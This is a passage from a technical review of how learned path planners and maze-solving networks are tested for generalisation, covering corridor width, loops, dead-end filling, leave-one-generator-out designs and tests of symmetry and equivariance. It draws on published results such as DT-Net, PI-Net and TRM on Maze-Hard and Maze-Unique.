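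Jestel and colleagues attribute the graph specialist's collisions to the angles of its training corridors, which did not prepare it for tight right-angle turns. Corridor width is another possible cause, because mazes can have narrower corridors than graph maps. If the maze widths were spread evenly over their range, about 27% of the mazes had corridors narrower than any the graph specialist had trained on. Sorting the test mazes by width would show whether the collisions happen mostly in the narrow ones.

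The maze specialist has a different problem on other maps, timing out on 29.5% of graph maps and 40.7% of tile maps. In Jestel and colleagues' example runs, it drives at a speed suited to corridors, overshoots the goal when no walls are nearby, and circles it until time runs out. A robot stuck in a dead end also times out, but a tester can tell the two failures apart by recording the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal when time runs out. Straight-line distance would not work, since a robot in a dead end may be separated from the goal by only a wall.

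### Planning, sight or speed

A robot may fail in a maze for at least three reasons. The network may be unable to work out a route from the information it has. It may lack information, because a laser cannot detect what is behind a wall. Or the robot may drive too fast for the corridors.

Jestel and colleagues helped to narrow this down with a second experiment, in which they trained four versions of the combined planner. The basic version receives only the three latest sensor readings. The others add a memory layer, directions along the next 2.5 metres of an A* path, or both. For comparison, they also tested a path follower that involves no learning and drives at a fixed speed toward a point half a metre ahead on the A* path.

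| Planner | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.7 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Memory | 98.7 | 81.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| A* directions | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| A* directions and memory | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| Path follower, 1.0 m/s | 99.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 96.8 |
| Path follower, 1.5 m/s | 97.6 | 34.0 | 68.1 | 46.8 | 61.7 |
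| Path follower, 2.0 m/s | 83.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 24.9 |

Giving the planner A* directions raises mean success from 90.2% to 98.9%, and most of the gain comes from mazes. Memory helps only when the planner doesn't have these directions.

The path follower can fail because of its speed even when its route is correct. At 1 metre per second it beats the basic learned planner, but at 2 metres per second it succeeds on less than 1% of mazes because it cannot slow down for tight passages. The learned planners can drive at up to 3 metres per second and brake when they need to. With A* directions, their successful runs took just under 8 seconds on average, compared with 15.4 seconds for the slow path follower. When the robot already has a good route, learning mainly helps it drive fast safely.

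Speed is probably not the main reason the combined planner fails in mazes, though. In the first experiment it failed in 23.3% of mazes, including 19.1% where it timed out. To check whether speed causes a specialist's frequent collisions, a tester could limit the robot to 1 metre per second and allow more time. If the collisions continue, the robot is steering into walls rather than braking too late.

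The training reward used in the first experiment does not explain the failures on mazes. In that experiment, the planners earned reward for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, which discourages the detours that mazes require. In the second, all four versions earned reward for progress along the A* path instead, but the basic version succeeded on only 70.3% of mazes, compared with 76.7% under the old reward.

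That leaves planning and sight. The A* directions cannot separate the two because A* has the whole map, so it gives the robot both a finished route and information from beyond the range of its sensors.

Memory recovers 10.7 of the 28.5 points that A* directions add on mazes, even though it provides no route and no view through walls. More than a third of the gap therefore seems to come from losing earlier sensor readings. This is only a rough estimate, because the versions with memory also used different training settings.

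A better memory layer might recover more. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the memory layer of a robot's planner. The success rate in mazes was 68.1% with the type of layer Jestel and colleagues used and 76.0% with one designed to track positions as the robot moves. In one example run with another standard layer, the robot kept looping in a dead-end corridor.

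To separate planning from sight, a tester needs to supply one without the other:

| Change to the planner | Adds information from beyond the sensors | Adds a route | Likely cause if maze success rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead map only | yes | no | lack of sight |
| Route computed from laser readings | no | yes | lack of planning |
| A* directions | yes | yes | either |

*Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (2024) tests agents that receive a simplified overhead map of an unfamiliar maze but no route. The simulator that Jestel and colleagues use can also supply an overhead map, so they could train agents this way without building new tools.

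*Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that could supply the route computed from laser readings. It picks random points within laser range and scores them higher if they are close to the goal, if the robot can reach them in a straight line, or if they lie near the closer end of an obstacle that blocks the way. The robot then heads for the highest-scoring point. The program needs no map and works with an existing planner without retraining. It remembers the robot's last eight positions, so a tester should compare it with a planner that has at least that much memory.

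#### When the directions are wrong

In simulation, A* always has the correct map, so the 98.9% doesn't show what the planner would do with a wrong route. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (Haro, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different robot, using a planner trained on paths that included detours and random errors. It succeeded on 87% of runs when given the best path and on 83% when given a poor one. A planner with no path also succeeded on 83%.

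Training only on the best paths gave a much more fragile planner. With poor paths at test time, it succeeded on 63% of routes shorter than 10 metres but only 5% of routes between 60 and 70 metres. The planner trained on imperfect paths succeeded on 89% and 70% of these routes, respectively.

Haro and colleagues also replaced one input at a time with zeros. Without the path, the robot explored and still reached the goal. Without the camera image, it followed the path and succeeded mainly when the path was short and fairly accurate. This is an easy way to find out which input a planner depends on, but if the network never received zeros in training, it may fail because the zeros are unfamiliar rather than because it needs the missing input.

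### Leaving one generator out

The combined planner trained on all four generators, so its 91.5% is an average of four held-out, in-distribution tests. It shows that one network can learn four kinds of map with almost no loss in performance on any of them. Jestel and colleagues call generator diversity the most important factor for generalisation, but they did not test the combined planner on a fifth kind of map.

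A trained network can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem than on familiar ones. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the result of an action in planning problems written as text, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The network ranked 128 possible results for each action. The right one was in its top five 54.6% of the time on new problems of a familiar kind, but only 6.6% of the time on unfamiliar kinds. Random guessing would give 3.9%.

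A leave-one-generator-out test measures this directly:

```
for each of the four generators:
    repeat three times, with a new random seed:
        train a planner on the other three generators
        choose which saved version to keep,
            using new maps from those three only
        test it on 1,000 maps from the generator left out
```

This takes 4 × 3 = 12 training runs, on top of the 15 that Jestel and colleagues have already done. Each run should again last 100 million steps so that the results are comparable with the existing table.

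Choosing the saved version that does best on the left-out maps would indirectly use those maps for training, so a tester needs a rule for making this choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for generalising to new kinds of data is incomplete without such a rule. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows a strict one that excludes the left-out data from training, tuning and selection. Jestel and colleagues chose their learning rate and reward weights with an automated search. If that search used maps from all four generators, a tester would have to repeat it for each set of three, in addition to the 12 runs.

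If the tile generator's labyrinth tile set stays in the training data when mazes are left out, the planner may still train on maps very like mazes. A stricter design treats each of the four tile sets as a separate source but leaves out mazes and labyrinths together. This gives six groups to leave out in turn, which takes 18 training runs with three seeds per group.

The existing table already supplies two figures to compare each new result with:

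| Generator left out | Best specialist from another generator | Combined planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 98.7% (tiles) | 99.1% |
| Maze | 58.9% (tiles) | 76.7% |
| Graph | 93.5% (tiles) | 97.0% |
| Tiles | 80.4% (graph) | 93.2% |

If a planner trained on everything except mazes succeeded on 59% of mazes, training on the additional generators would have given no benefit over training on tile maps alone. A success rate near 77% would mean that the planner did not need to train on mazes. The test is most informative for mazes and tile maps, because the corresponding figures are close together for the other generators.

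More diverse training data may not help. In *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates people's mental workload during different tasks, training on several tasks was significantly better than training on the best single task in only one of eight comparisons.

In *GNN-DIP*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test on a path planner that divides a three-dimensional space into boxes. A network scores the openings between the boxes so that the search tries promising routes first. They trained the network on offices, mazes, layered buildings and warehouses, then retrained it without the kind of map used in each test. In six of seven test scenarios, path lengths stayed within 0.1% of the fully trained version's. In the seventh, a dense maze, the path was 13% longer.

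This result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. The planner reached the goal every time, but its search finds a route whenever one exists, however bad the network's scores are. In four of the six successful scenarios, the planner finds equally short paths without the network, so comparing path lengths could not have revealed a failure to generalise. In the other two, the network shortens the path by about 4% whether or not it trained on that kind of map. In the dense maze, the planner did worse with the network trained without mazes than with no network.

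Search time gives better evidence of transfer. In a dense office, the planner took 185 milliseconds to find its first path without a network, 88 with the fully trained network, and 78 with a network that had never trained on offices.

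## Changing one property at a time: size, loops and starting position

Switching generators changes many properties of the maps at once. When Jestel and colleagues' graph specialist crashed in mazes, the cause could have been the right-angled turns, the narrower corridors or both. A more precise test keeps the training generator and changes one setting. If the planner then fails, the cause must be that setting or something that changes with it.

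Knutson and colleagues tested two published maze solvers this way. Both had trained on the same 50,000 depth-first mazes, which measure 9 by 9 cells, have no loops, and always place the start at a dead end. DT-Net, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2022, is a recurrent network whose block of layers runs as many times as the tester chooses. PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues published the same year, is an implicit network. It also has one repeated block, but its answer is the state that the block leaves unchanged, which a numerical solver must find. Each network has about 780,000 weights.

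Knutson and colleagues varied the size of the mazes, the starting position and the number of loops. They counted a maze as solved if the output was a valid path of the shortest possible length. Both networks solved every 9-by-9 maze of the kind they were trained on.

### Larger mazes

Each layer of these networks passes information only between nearby cells, so information needs many layers to cross a long corridor. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that fixed-depth networks did best on 9-by-9 mazes and worst on 13-by-13 ones. A recurrent network can avoid this limit by running for more iterations.

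Knutson and colleagues tested 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59 by 59, and it did no better with 3,000 iterations than with 1,000.

A network can solve 100 mazes out of 100 and still have a small failure rate. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) tested Bansal and colleagues' design on 10,000 mazes of 59 by 59 cells. It solved 97.3% of them in 1,000 iterations. A network with that success rate has about a 6% chance of solving 100 mazes out of 100. The earlier test also ran for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

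Etcheverry and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, a neural cellular automaton, on 9-by-9 mazes. Each cell repeatedly updates itself from the 3-by-3 square around it, and all cells share the same 10,000 weights. The automaton solved 100% of mazes at both 59 by 59 and 201 by 201. Bansal and colleagues' older design solved 74% at the larger size, but it ran for 2,000 iterations and the automaton ran for 13,000, so it may have scored lower partly because it had too few iterations. If the longest route in a depth-first maze of that size passes through half the cells, it is about 10,000 steps long.

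Other inference settings also affect results. PI-Net's solver has a memory limit, which the published code appears to set at 40. At 40, PI-Net failed on every 49-by-49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000. A tester who had kept the original value would have blamed the network for failures caused by the solver's settings.

Stopping DT-Net when its output stops changing is safer than waiting for its internal state to settle. On 98 of 100 mazes at 59 by 59, the internal state ended up alternating between two values, although the answers were correct. A program that waited for it to settle would never stop on those mazes. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, a 2026 paper, tracks the output in a separate check of DT-Net on 32 mazes per size. A pixel's prediction last changed at iteration 6.2 on average in 9-by-9 mazes and at 19.7 in 33-by-33 mazes. The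 network solved all 32 of the 9-by-9 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120, so extra iterations did no harm there.

Scores from size tests are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Metriplector* (2026) reports that a network trained on 15-by-15 loop-free mazes reached an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.99 at 39 by 39. F1 falls when a network misses path cells or marks cells that are not on the path. A network that misses five cells of a 100-cell path and marks no wrong ones has an F1 of 0.97, but it has not solved the maze.

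Making a maze larger also makes its routes and dead ends longer. A tester can separate route length from size by choosing starts and goals that are close together on large mazes.

### Starts with more than one way out

In the training mazes, exactly one open cell touches the start. Knutson and colleagues dropped this rule and drew the start at random from the whole maze, without adding loops. On 9-by-9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. With 100 mazes, the margins of error are about nine percentage points for DT-Net and five for PI-Net. More iterations did not improve accuracy.

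The averages understate the effect because random starts include some dead ends. If 15% of the random starts were dead ends and DT-Net solved all of those, it failed on about a third of the rest. Longer routes cannot explain these failures, since a dead end is usually farther from the goal than a random cell is.

Accuracy fell as the number of open cells around the start rose, but the share of failures changed little as the mazes grew. Mistakes were often in the start cell or right beside it, although some outputs were missing large parts of the path.

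A regularity in the training tasks may explain the mistakes. When the start is a dead end, its only open neighbour is always on the path, so a network could learn to mark every open cell next to the start. This rule fails when there is more than one. It would fit the position of the mistakes, the effect of extra neighbours and the lack of an effect from size. It cannot be the whole explanation, because DT-Net solved many mazes whose start had more than one open neighbour. A tester could check it by counting how often the wrongly marked cells touch the start.

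### Loops and dead-end filling

Loops reduced accuracy the most. The accuracy of both networks dropped steeply as soon as the percolation setting rose above 0. DT-Net's output stopped changing within 30 iterations, so more iterations would not have helped. Its wrong answers resembled those of dead-end filling, which blocks dead ends until none are left.

Depth-first search can produce this loop-free maze. The numbers show the order in which the procedure blocks cells, and the dots mark the cells it leaves open.

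```
S  #  5  4  3
.  #  6  #  2
.  8  7  #  1
.  #  #  #  #
.  .  .  .  G
```

Cell 1 is the only dead end apart from S and G. Blocking it turns cell 2 into a dead end, which is blocked next, and this continues through cell 8. The cell to the left of 8 still has two open neighbours, one above and one below, so the procedure stops. The nine remaining cells form the correct path of eight moves.

Now open the wall to the left of cell 1:

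```
S  #  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  #
.  .  .  .  G
```

The shortest path is unchanged, and the loop lies entirely off it. But every open cell other than S and G now has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling blocks nothing and returns all 18 open cells. A cell in a loop can never become a dead end, so a single loop anywhere in the maze makes the procedure fail.

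This maze has four walls that a generator could open, and each has a different effect:

| Wall opened | Effect on the task | Cells left by dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | One route, of eight moves | 9 |
| Row 3, column 4 | None, because the loop is off the route | 18 |
| Row 4, column 3 | A second route, also of eight moves | 12 |
| Row 4, column 5 | A second route, of twelve moves, and a second way into the goal | 18 |
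| Row 1, column 2 | A second route, of twelve moves, and a second way out of the start | 14 |

The percolation setting mixes these four changes, so sorting the mazes by where their loops are gives a cleaner test. If a planner fails on a maze whose loop is off the route, the cause cannot be having to choose between two routes.

### How closely DT-Net matches the procedure

Knutson and colleagues compared the networks with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation settings. DT-Net's output was identical to that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where both were wrong. PI-Net's output looked similar but usually had pieces missing, so it rarely matched exactly.

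The evidence comes from the mazes with loops, because every correct solver matches dead-end filling on mazes without them. On a maze with a loop, a solver that finds the shortest path never matches dead-end filling. The high overall match is therefore strong evidence that DT-Net's outputs follow dead-end filling when the start is a dead end.

The results for other starts are evidence against DT-Net having learned dead-end filling, which doesn't need the start to be a dead end. If S moves two cells down in the loop-free maze above, it has three open neighbours. The procedure then blocks the two cells above S as well as the numbered branch, and leaves the correct path of six moves. DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9-by-9 mazes with randomly drawn starts, all of which dead-end filling would have solved. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned the procedure only approximately.

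A very small network can learn dead-end filling properly. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a solver with 18 weights on loop-free 30-by-30 mazes in 0.13 seconds. The solver starts with every open cell marked as part of the path, then unmarks cells one at a time, based on the 3-by-3 square around each. The learned weights make each step remove a dead end. The solver solved every test maze in this loop-free set, Maze-Unique, but none in Maze-Hard, a set with loops.

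Hoover and colleagues then added 11 weights and a layer of values that shrink with distance from the goal. After training on Maze-Hard, this version solved 999 of its 1,000 test mazes. The extra layer let the planner tell which side of a loop is shorter, which dead-end filling cannot do. A perfect score on loop-free mazes is therefore no evidence that a planner can compare routes.

### How many loops a setting adds

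A 9-by-9 maze has 5 by 5 maze cells and 16 walls that a generator can open. At a percolation setting of 0.01, the chance that all 16 stay closed is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so about 15% of mazes get at least one loop. Larger mazes have far more walls, and the same setting has a very different effect on them:

| Grid size | Walls that can open | Average loops at 0.01 | Mazes without loops |
|---|---|---|---|
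| 9 by 9 | 16 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 19 by 19 | 81 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 29 by 29 | 196 | 1.96 | 14% |
| 59 by 59 | 841 | 8.4 | 0.02% |
| 99 by 99 | 2,401 | 24 | almost none |

The last column also gives the accuracy of dead-end filling, because the procedure fails on every maze with a loop. On 9-by-9 mazes, its accuracy would fall to 44% at a setting of 0.05 and 19% at 0.1. A tester can plot these predictions beside a network's results. If the curves coincide, the network may be filling dead ends, and the tester can then compare its outputs with the procedure's on individual mazes.

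Size and loops are therefore not independent at a fixed setting. A planner that handles size well but fails on loops would seem unable to handle larger mazes. To avoid this, the generator can open an exact number of walls:

```
make a perfect maze of the chosen size
list the walls that are still closed
open k of them, chosen at random
```

Keeping k at 1 as the size changes rules out the number of loops as a cause of any change in accuracy. Raising k from 0 to 1, 2 and 4 at a fixed size tests the effect of loops alone. Adjusting the setting instead controls the number of loops less precisely. Settings of 1/16 at 9 by 9 and 1/841 at 59 by 59 both give one loop on average, but more than a third of the mazes would have none.

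Opening walls also removes dead ends. At a setting of 0.2, a dead end away from the maze's edge remains one only if its three other walls stay closed, which happens 51% of the time. A dead end in a corner has only one other wall that can be opened, so it remains one 80% of the time. If the start must be a dead end, raising the setting therefore puts a larger share of starts in the corners. A tester can prevent this by choosing the start and goal before opening any walls and keeping the walls around them closed.

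### Retraining with loops

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes with loops, using 100,000 mazes for each percolation setting and holding back a tenth for validation. They retrained DT-Net, replaced PI-Net with a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and added an ordinary network with a fixed depth of 30 layers. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and percolation setting.

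Raising the training setting from 0 to just 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, particularly for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues call the jump surprising, but a setting of 0.01 puts loops in about 13,000 of the 90,000 training mazes. A network that fills dead ends would get all of those wrong, so training strongly favours a different method. Most of the test mazes also contain loops, so a network that can handle only loop-free mazes would score low overall.

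However, the networks trained with loops did worse on larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when trained without loops, but failed on some of them when trained with loops. Training with loops also made its outputs less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known algorithm. One interpretation is that the network learned an approximate method that works on more kinds of maze but fails over long distances, instead of an exact method that works only without loops.

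The number of loops may explain some of the decline. At a setting of 0.01, only about 1% of 9-by-9 training mazes have more than one loop, but almost every 59-by-59 test maze does. Tests on large loop-free mazes avoid this problem, as would tests with exactly one loop at every size.

Network design also had an effect. Among the networks trained on mazes without loops, IT-Net solved the most mazes with loops, so a result for one design may not apply to another. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so the results do not measure variation between training runs.

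### Scoring mazes that have several shortest paths

A loop can create two equally short routes, as opening the wall in row 4, column 3 of the small maze does. Several such loops in a row multiply the number of shortest paths, so nine separate two-way choices give 512. According to Hoover and colleagues, every Maze-Hard maze in their development set has at least that many. The dataset labels only one path per maze as correct, chosen by a fixed preference for some directions over others.

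A test that requires an exact match with the labelled path penalises planners for choosing a different but equally short route. The model in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) matched the labelled path on 88.3% of Maze-Hard mazes but found a shortest path on 94.8%. More than half of its mismatches were therefore shortest paths, which a tester who measured only exact matches could mistake for planning failures.

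The labels can also spoil training. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network of about 7 million weights that refines its answer over many iterations, was originally trained on Maze-Hard with rotated and mirrored copies of each maze. Each copy's label was the original path, rotated or mirrored with the maze, so the labels no longer all followed the same preference for directions. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy without the copies, 11.7% with them, and 94.5% after recalculating the path for each copy. The last figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the saved version of the model that did best on the test set.

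When adding loops, a tester should therefore accept any shortest path, as Knutson and colleagues did. Otherwise accuracy could fall even if the planner handles loops perfectly. A tester can also control the number of shortest paths directly. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) describes a generator that builds mazes with a chosen number of separate, equally long routes, for example as a ring or a comb of parallel corridors.

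### Recursive models on other mazes

Researchers often use mazes to compare recent recursive models such as TRM and the larger Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. Most of these comparisons use the same kind of maze for training and testing. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, adds out-of-distribution tests for arithmetic and the Game of Life, a grid simulation, but keeps the standard test set for mazes.

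Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, created Maze-Unique to remove the problem of multiple shortest paths. Its mazes are 30 by 30 and, according to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), have no loops and a path of 100 to 140 cells. Models trained on these mazes had very mixed results:

| Model | Huang and colleagues | Hoover and colleagues, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0.3% | 40.0% ± 33.9 |
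| TRM | 44.9% | 92.2% ± 13.4 |

The plus-minus figures are standard deviations between training runs. TRM's results are consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 77%. With this much variation, a single run on loop-free mazes and another on mazes with loops could differ by tens of percentage points even if loops had no effect, so a tester needs several runs on each type of maze.

These scores also show that loop-free mazes are difficult for some networks. In published results, HRM scored 74.5% when trained and tested on Maze-Hard, well above either of its averages on Maze-Unique, even though an 18-weight solver can learn Maze-Unique perfectly.

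In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a recursive network on 1,000 Maze-Hard mazes. The network is a cellular automaton that learns which nearby or distant cells to read from. They tested it without further training on mazes from another generator, a version of Prim's algorithm, using 1,000 mazes at each of two sizes.

| Test mazes | Valid path | Shortest path |
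|---|---|---|
| Maze-Hard, 30 by 30 | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Prim, 30 by 30 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Prim, 20 by 20 | 100% | 100% |

The network did better on the unfamiliar Prim mazes than on the familiar mazes, but the Prim mazes were probably easier, since textbook Prim mazes have no loops and tend to have short routes. The test shows that the network can cope with different wall densities and corridor shapes, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar loops, because the network had trained on mazes with loops.

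On 0.6% of the 30-by-30 Prim mazes, the network's path was valid but not the shortest. A perfect maze has only one route between any two cells, so either the output included extra cells or the generator created loops. Counting the loops would show which explanation is right. Spitznagel and Keuper could then open a fixed number of extra walls in the same Prim mazes to measure the effect of loops separately from the effect of changing the generator.

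## Testing reliance on symmetry and repeated patterns

If one half of every training map mirrors the other, a planner could read the obstacles in one half and assume that the other half matches. UPF includes a generator meant to test whether planners do this. It fills one quadrant with random noise and mirrors it into the other three. Ananikian and colleagues expect these maps to be easier to exploit than ordinary noise.

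### What mirroring produces

Here is a 2-by-2 quadrant mirrored into a 4-by-4 map, with the same map after a quarter turn beside it.

```
mirrored map       after a quarter turn
.  #  #  .         .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .         #  .  .  #
.  .  .  .         #  .  .  #
.  #  #  .         .  .  .  .
```

The first map stays the same when flipped left to right or top to bottom, so it also stays the same under a half turn, which is equivalent to doing both flips. A quarter turn produces a different map. The UPF generator is called "Rotational Symmetry", but mirroring gives only half-turn rotational symmetry. To get quarter-turn symmetry, a generator has to rotate the quadrant into each position instead. Anyone rebuilding the set should check whether the code mirrors or rotates the quadrant.

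On a 64-by-64 map, each quadrant measures 32 by 32, so only 1,024 of the 4,096 cells are independent. The costs that a network has to predict are still never symmetric, because the remaining cost is zero only at the goal and no cell is its own mirror image, since the centre lines run between cells. A path can be its own mirror image only if the goal is the mirror image of the start. A planner therefore can't solve one quadrant and copy the answer into the others, and at most it can skip reading the other three.

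### Why the UPF scores do not answer the question

The published UPF averages include no separate score for the mirrored maps. Even a separate score would not show whether planners learn to rely on symmetry, because UPath's training maps of noise and simple shapes had no overall symmetry to learn. A circle or a cross is itself symmetric, but its position does not help predict what is on the other side of the map.

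None of the test's ten sources is plain noise, so a tester would have no comparison to show whether a good score on mirrored maps came from the symmetry or from easy tasks. Mirroring makes maps easier to cross. If half the cells are open, a straight move can cross the vertical centre line in 32 of the 64 rows on average, because the cell opposite each open cell beside the line is also open. With four independent quadrants, the average is 16 rows.

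### A paired test for map symmetry

A better test uses two planners with the same network and training schedule. The first trains on maps with four independent quadrants, and the second trains on the same set with half the maps replaced by mirrored ones. To keep the centre lines equally easy to cross in both kinds of map, the generator can mirror the cells directly beside those lines in every map and draw only the remaining cells independently in the unmirrored maps.

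Both planners then face three test sets: mirrored maps, maps with independent quadrants, and altered maps. An altered map is a mirrored map with a blocked cell on the shortest path, whose mirror images stay open:

```
make a mirrored map and draw a start and a goal
find a shortest path
for each cell between start and goal on the path, in random order:
    block the cell, but leave its three mirror images open
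    if the goal is still reachable and the shortest path is longer:
        keep the altered map and stop
    otherwise reopen the cell
```

On open maps, one blocked cell may not lengthen the path, and the tester may have to block several together. In this four-neighbour example, the altered cell is marked x:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  .  #  .
.  #  .  .  #  .
.  #  .  .  #  .
S  #  G  .  #  .
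.  x  .  .  .  .
```

The path goes under the wall in four moves if x is open, and over the top in ten if x is blocked. A planner that reads only the top-left quadrant would treat x as open, because the matching gap at the top is open.

The results should depend on what the second planner has learned. Each entry compares it with the first planner on the same maps.

| What the second planner does | Mirrored maps | Independent quadrants | Altered maps |
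|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores symmetry | same | same | same |
| Treats every map as symmetric | better | worse | worse |
| Relies on symmetry if the map looks symmetric | better | same | worse |
| Uses symmetry but checks the actual obstacles | better | same | same |

We need the altered maps to distinguish the last two rows, because a map with one changed cell still looks symmetric. Training only on mirrored maps would make the result in the second row more likely, because the training set would contain no maps on which the assumption fails.

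The following expansions ratios are invented to show the calculation:

| Planner | Mirrored maps | Independent quadrants | Altered maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (no mirrored training maps) | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Second (half mirrored training maps) | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Blocking the cell raises the first planner's ratio by 6 percentage points and the second's by 18. The first planner never had symmetry to rely on, so its 6-point rise is an estimate of how much harder the alteration makes the task. The second planner's additional 12 points are evidence that it relied on symmetry. Its results on independent quadrants are almost the same as the first planner's, which fits the third row of predictions.

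Each altered map has a mirrored original with the same start and goal, so the tester can calculate the 12-point difference pair by pair. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 40 points in the differences, the 95% interval would be about 12 ± 2.5 points. Pairing can improve precision a lot. In *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, Sevincel (2026) compared a learned planner with a straight line from start to goal on the same 500 problems. The standard error was 1.0 points for the paired difference and 2.2 for either success rate alone. Even with pairing, each planner needs several training runs.

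### Symmetry of the planner

Rotating a map by 90 degrees rotates the correct path with it, whether or not the map itself is symmetric. A planner is called equivariant if its answer rotates too. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, distinguish this symmetry between maps from symmetry within one map. An equivariant planner need not use symmetry within a map. A*, for example, finds equally long paths on a map and its rotated copy, but it does not search a symmetric map differently from any other map.

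A square grid has eight exact transformations, counting the one that changes nothing: four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip. They give a simple turn-and-compare test:

```
for each task:
    plan on the original map
    for each of the seven other transformations:
        transform the map, start and goal together, and plan again
        transform the new answer back
        compare it with the original answer
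```

The test checks whether a planner's own outputs agree with each other, so it needs no reference answers. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses mirrored and resized maps to check programs that predict where people will walk. For path planners, the tester should compare predicted values or path lengths instead of the cells on the path, because when several shortest paths exist, even A* may return a different one on a rotated map, depending on how it breaks ties.

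The tester should also check that a planner can fail the test. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that the largest mismatch for a fully equivariant planner was about 0.0000001, which is rounding error. When the same planning procedure used an ordinary network to predict the effects of its actions, the mismatch was 1.35.

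On altered maps, the same test can show which part of the map a planner uses. In the example above, a planner that uses only the top-left quadrant misses the blocked cell at the bottom left. Flipping the map top to bottom moves the blocked cell into that quadrant, so the planner's answer changes. The flip would reveal nothing on a perfectly mirrored map, because all four quadrants hold the same information.

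Rotated maps also make an unusually clean out-of-distribution test, because rotation leaves path lengths, loops and dead ends unchanged. In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) trained game-playing agents on five 14-by-14 mazes, then tested them on the same mazes, rotated copies and new mazes. The equivariant agent earned as much reward on the rotated copies as on the originals, while the standard agent did much worse on the copies. The difference between the agents shrank when both trained on at least 20 times as many mazes. A planner may therefore fail this test because it trained on too few maps, which is easy to fix with a generator.

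### Planners with built-in symmetry

There are three common ways to make a planner equivariant. The simplest is to add rotated copies of the training maps, which makes the planner only approximately equivariant. The second is to rotate every task to a standard orientation before the network receives it. The third is to build the symmetry into the network's layers, which guarantees exact equivariance.

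Zhao and colleagues applied the third approach to two existing planners. A Value Iteration Network (VIN) repeatedly updates each cell's value from its neighbours' values, and ConvGPPN is a related design with a memory unit. The researchers trained ordinary and symmetric versions of both on 10,000 random maps of each size and tested them on 2,000 new maps.

| Planner | Success, 15 by 15 | Success, 50 by 50 |
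|---|---|---|
| VIN | 66.97% | 57.92% |
| Symmetric VIN | 98.99% | 86.20% |
| ConvGPPN | 99.75% | 97.21% |
| Symmetric ConvGPPN | 99.98% | 99.49% |

The weaker planner gained far more. The symmetric versions also have wider internal layers, which may account for part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues expect symmetric planners to have an even larger advantage on symmetric maps, but they included no such maps in the test. Their results on the planner's symmetry therefore don't show whether it exploits symmetry in a map.

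Planners with built-in symmetry often differ from their baselines in other ways that could explain better results. One maze solver in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* treats all of a cell's neighbours alike, so rotating the maze cannot affect the solver's performance. It solved 99.9% of the mazes in the Maze-Unique set, compared with 18.6% for a transformer of similar size. But the transformer reached 99.4% when its connections were restricted to adjacent open cells. Information about which cells connect may therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

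Sevincel tested the second approach, putting each problem in a standard position, on a point-like robot among 40 obstacles in three dimensions. The method places the origin midway between the start and the goal and points the first axis at the goal. This raised the share of collision-free paths from 14.6% to 51.1%, compared with 15.6% for a straight line. The start and goal do not fix the rotation around the line that joins them, but three ways of handling that rotation each added less than one percentage point. *BridgeFlow* (2026) uses the same idea in two dimensions, where the start and goal fix the rotation completely.

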